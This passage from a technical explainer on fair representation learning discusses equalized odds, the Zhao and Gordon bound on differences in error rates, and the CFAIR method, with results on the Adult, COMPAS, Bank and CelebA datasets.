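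When ε is small and the compression cap is loose, the best utility for a binary A is about ½ε²σ², as in their work on parity. If Y is also binary, the singular value σ equals 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between Y and A, so each bit of leakage allows about 1/ρ² bits of utility. In their example, where ρ is 0.31, the approximation fails at the largest ε they plot, 0.05, because it gives 0.019 bits of utility when X contains only 0.014 bits about Y.

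The assumption about X fails whenever the inputs reveal A in ways unrelated to Y, as postal codes often do. Equalized odds can then reduce accuracy as much as independence does. In the earlier coin example, Y and A are independent fair coins and the encoder receives only their sum. When Y is 0, the inputs 0 and 1 reveal A, so equalized odds requires the encoder to give them the same distribution of codes. The same applies to the inputs 1 and 2 when Y is 1. All three inputs must therefore share one distribution, and accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, as it does under independence. Z also cannot show whether the sum is 1, which independence would allow.

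Xu also describes the frontier between utility and violation. As under independence, the frontier is concave if we may pick one of two predictors at random and reveal which we picked. To trace the frontier on real data, Xu trained networks with a penalty that estimates I(Ŷ; A | Y) from counts.

The trade-off between utility and violation varied between datasets. On Bank, the networks could remove much of the violation with little loss of utility, but utility fell steeply as the violation approached zero. On Adult and COMPAS, utility fell gradually. On Adult, a network that received only X had almost no violation, and a network that also received A had higher utility but a clearly positive violation, as the theorem predicts. The steep drop on Bank could partly reflect imperfect training.

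On CelebA, several older methods appeared fair when Xu examined only their yes-or-no decisions, but their predicted probabilities still depended on the sensitive attribute. This matters if a lender shares scores instead of decisions, because the recipient could choose a different threshold.

### Equal error rates

Independence can also make the groups' error rates more similar, a goal called accuracy parity. Zhao and Gordon prove that for any classifier that uses Z,

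|e₀ − e₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + TV + D

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lowest error rates any rule based on Z can reach in each group. TV is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, and D is how often the two groups' best rules disagree, measured in whichever group gives the smaller value.

The proof compares the classifier with each group's best rule. In group 0, the classifier's error rate differs by at most n₀ from its rate of disagreement with that group's best rule. Replacing this rule with group 1's best rule changes the disagreement rate by at most D, and measuring it in group 1 instead changes it by at most TV. Converting the disagreement rate back to an error rate, now in group 1, adds at most n₁.

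Full invariance makes TV zero. If the labels are also noiseless given Z and the groups share a best rule, the two error rates must be equal. These three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal, because the bound also applies to a classifier that rejects everyone, whose error rates are the base rates p₀ and p₁. The right-hand side is the same for every classifier, so it cannot be smaller than the base-rate gap. If it already equals this gap, making Z invariant can reduce TV only by increasing the other terms.

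The three-code encoder from the lender's files shows how this can widen the difference in error rates. Before encoding, the error rate can be zero in both groups. Afterwards, the best rule for applicants with code 2 differs between the groups, and a firm that approves only code 1 has an error rate of zero in group 0 but 20% in group 1. The firm could equalise the error rates at 10% by approving a random half of the applicants with code 2, but the representation doesn't force it to. When Y equals A, the gap in error rates can widen from zero to 100 percentage points.

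On the Adult dataset, invariance had little effect on this gap. Zhao and Gordon report the sums and differences of their network's error rates for men and women, from which each rate can be calculated.

| Weight on the adversary | Error, men | Error, women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 11.5 points |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 10.6 points |
| 5 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 11.2 points |

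The difference narrowed by about one point only because predictions for women worsened faster than those for men, and it widened again at the highest weight. Zhao and Gordon regard the results as consistent with their bound. But the bound is at least the base-rate gap of 19.7 points, so it would have allowed a much larger difference than any in the table.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) pursues equal error rates more directly. Its method, CFAIR, aligns the groups' representations separately for each label. It uses two adversaries, one trained to predict A among people with Y = 0 and the other among people with Y = 1. If even the best possible adversaries can't do better than chance, any classifier that uses Z satisfies equalized odds. CFAIR also replaces ordinary error with the sum of the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative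 rate (FNR), so a classifier can't score well by ignoring the rarer label.

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same FPR and FNR. The error rate in a group with base rate p is p · FNR + (1 − p) · FPR, so

|e₀ − e₁| = |p₀ − p₁| · |FPR − FNR|

Equalized odds therefore gives equal error rates only if the base rates are equal or the classifier's false positive rate (FPR) equals its false negative rate (FNR). In the credit-score example both rates are 35%, so both groups have the same error rate. But if a classifier on Adult satisfied equalized odds with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 45%, the groups' error rates would differ by about 8 points.

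Zhao and colleagues also prove that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a parity gap no larger than the base-rate gap. In the best case, the base-rate lower bound on the groups' summed error therefore falls to zero. The error may still be large because the inputs may be uninformative or reveal A in ways unrelated to Y.

Zhao and colleagues compared CFAIR with a version that uses the ordinary prediction loss, with the methods of Madras and colleagues and of Edwards and Storkey, and with an unconstrained network. On Adult, CFAIR brought the difference in error rates close to zero at its highest penalty weight, while every other method left it at about 12 points. The version with the ordinary loss also aligned the representations within each label, so alignment alone did not equalise the error rates. CFAIR's summed error rose considerably, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the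 balanced loss. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so giving both labels equal weight makes the classifier produce more false positives.

The labels are much more balanced in COMPAS, where 40.0% of white defendants and 52.9% of Black defendants reoffended. On this dataset, CFAIR reduced the differences in error rates, approval rates and equalized odds, and its summed error rose less than that of the other fair methods. Every fair method still lost some accuracy as its penalty weight increased.
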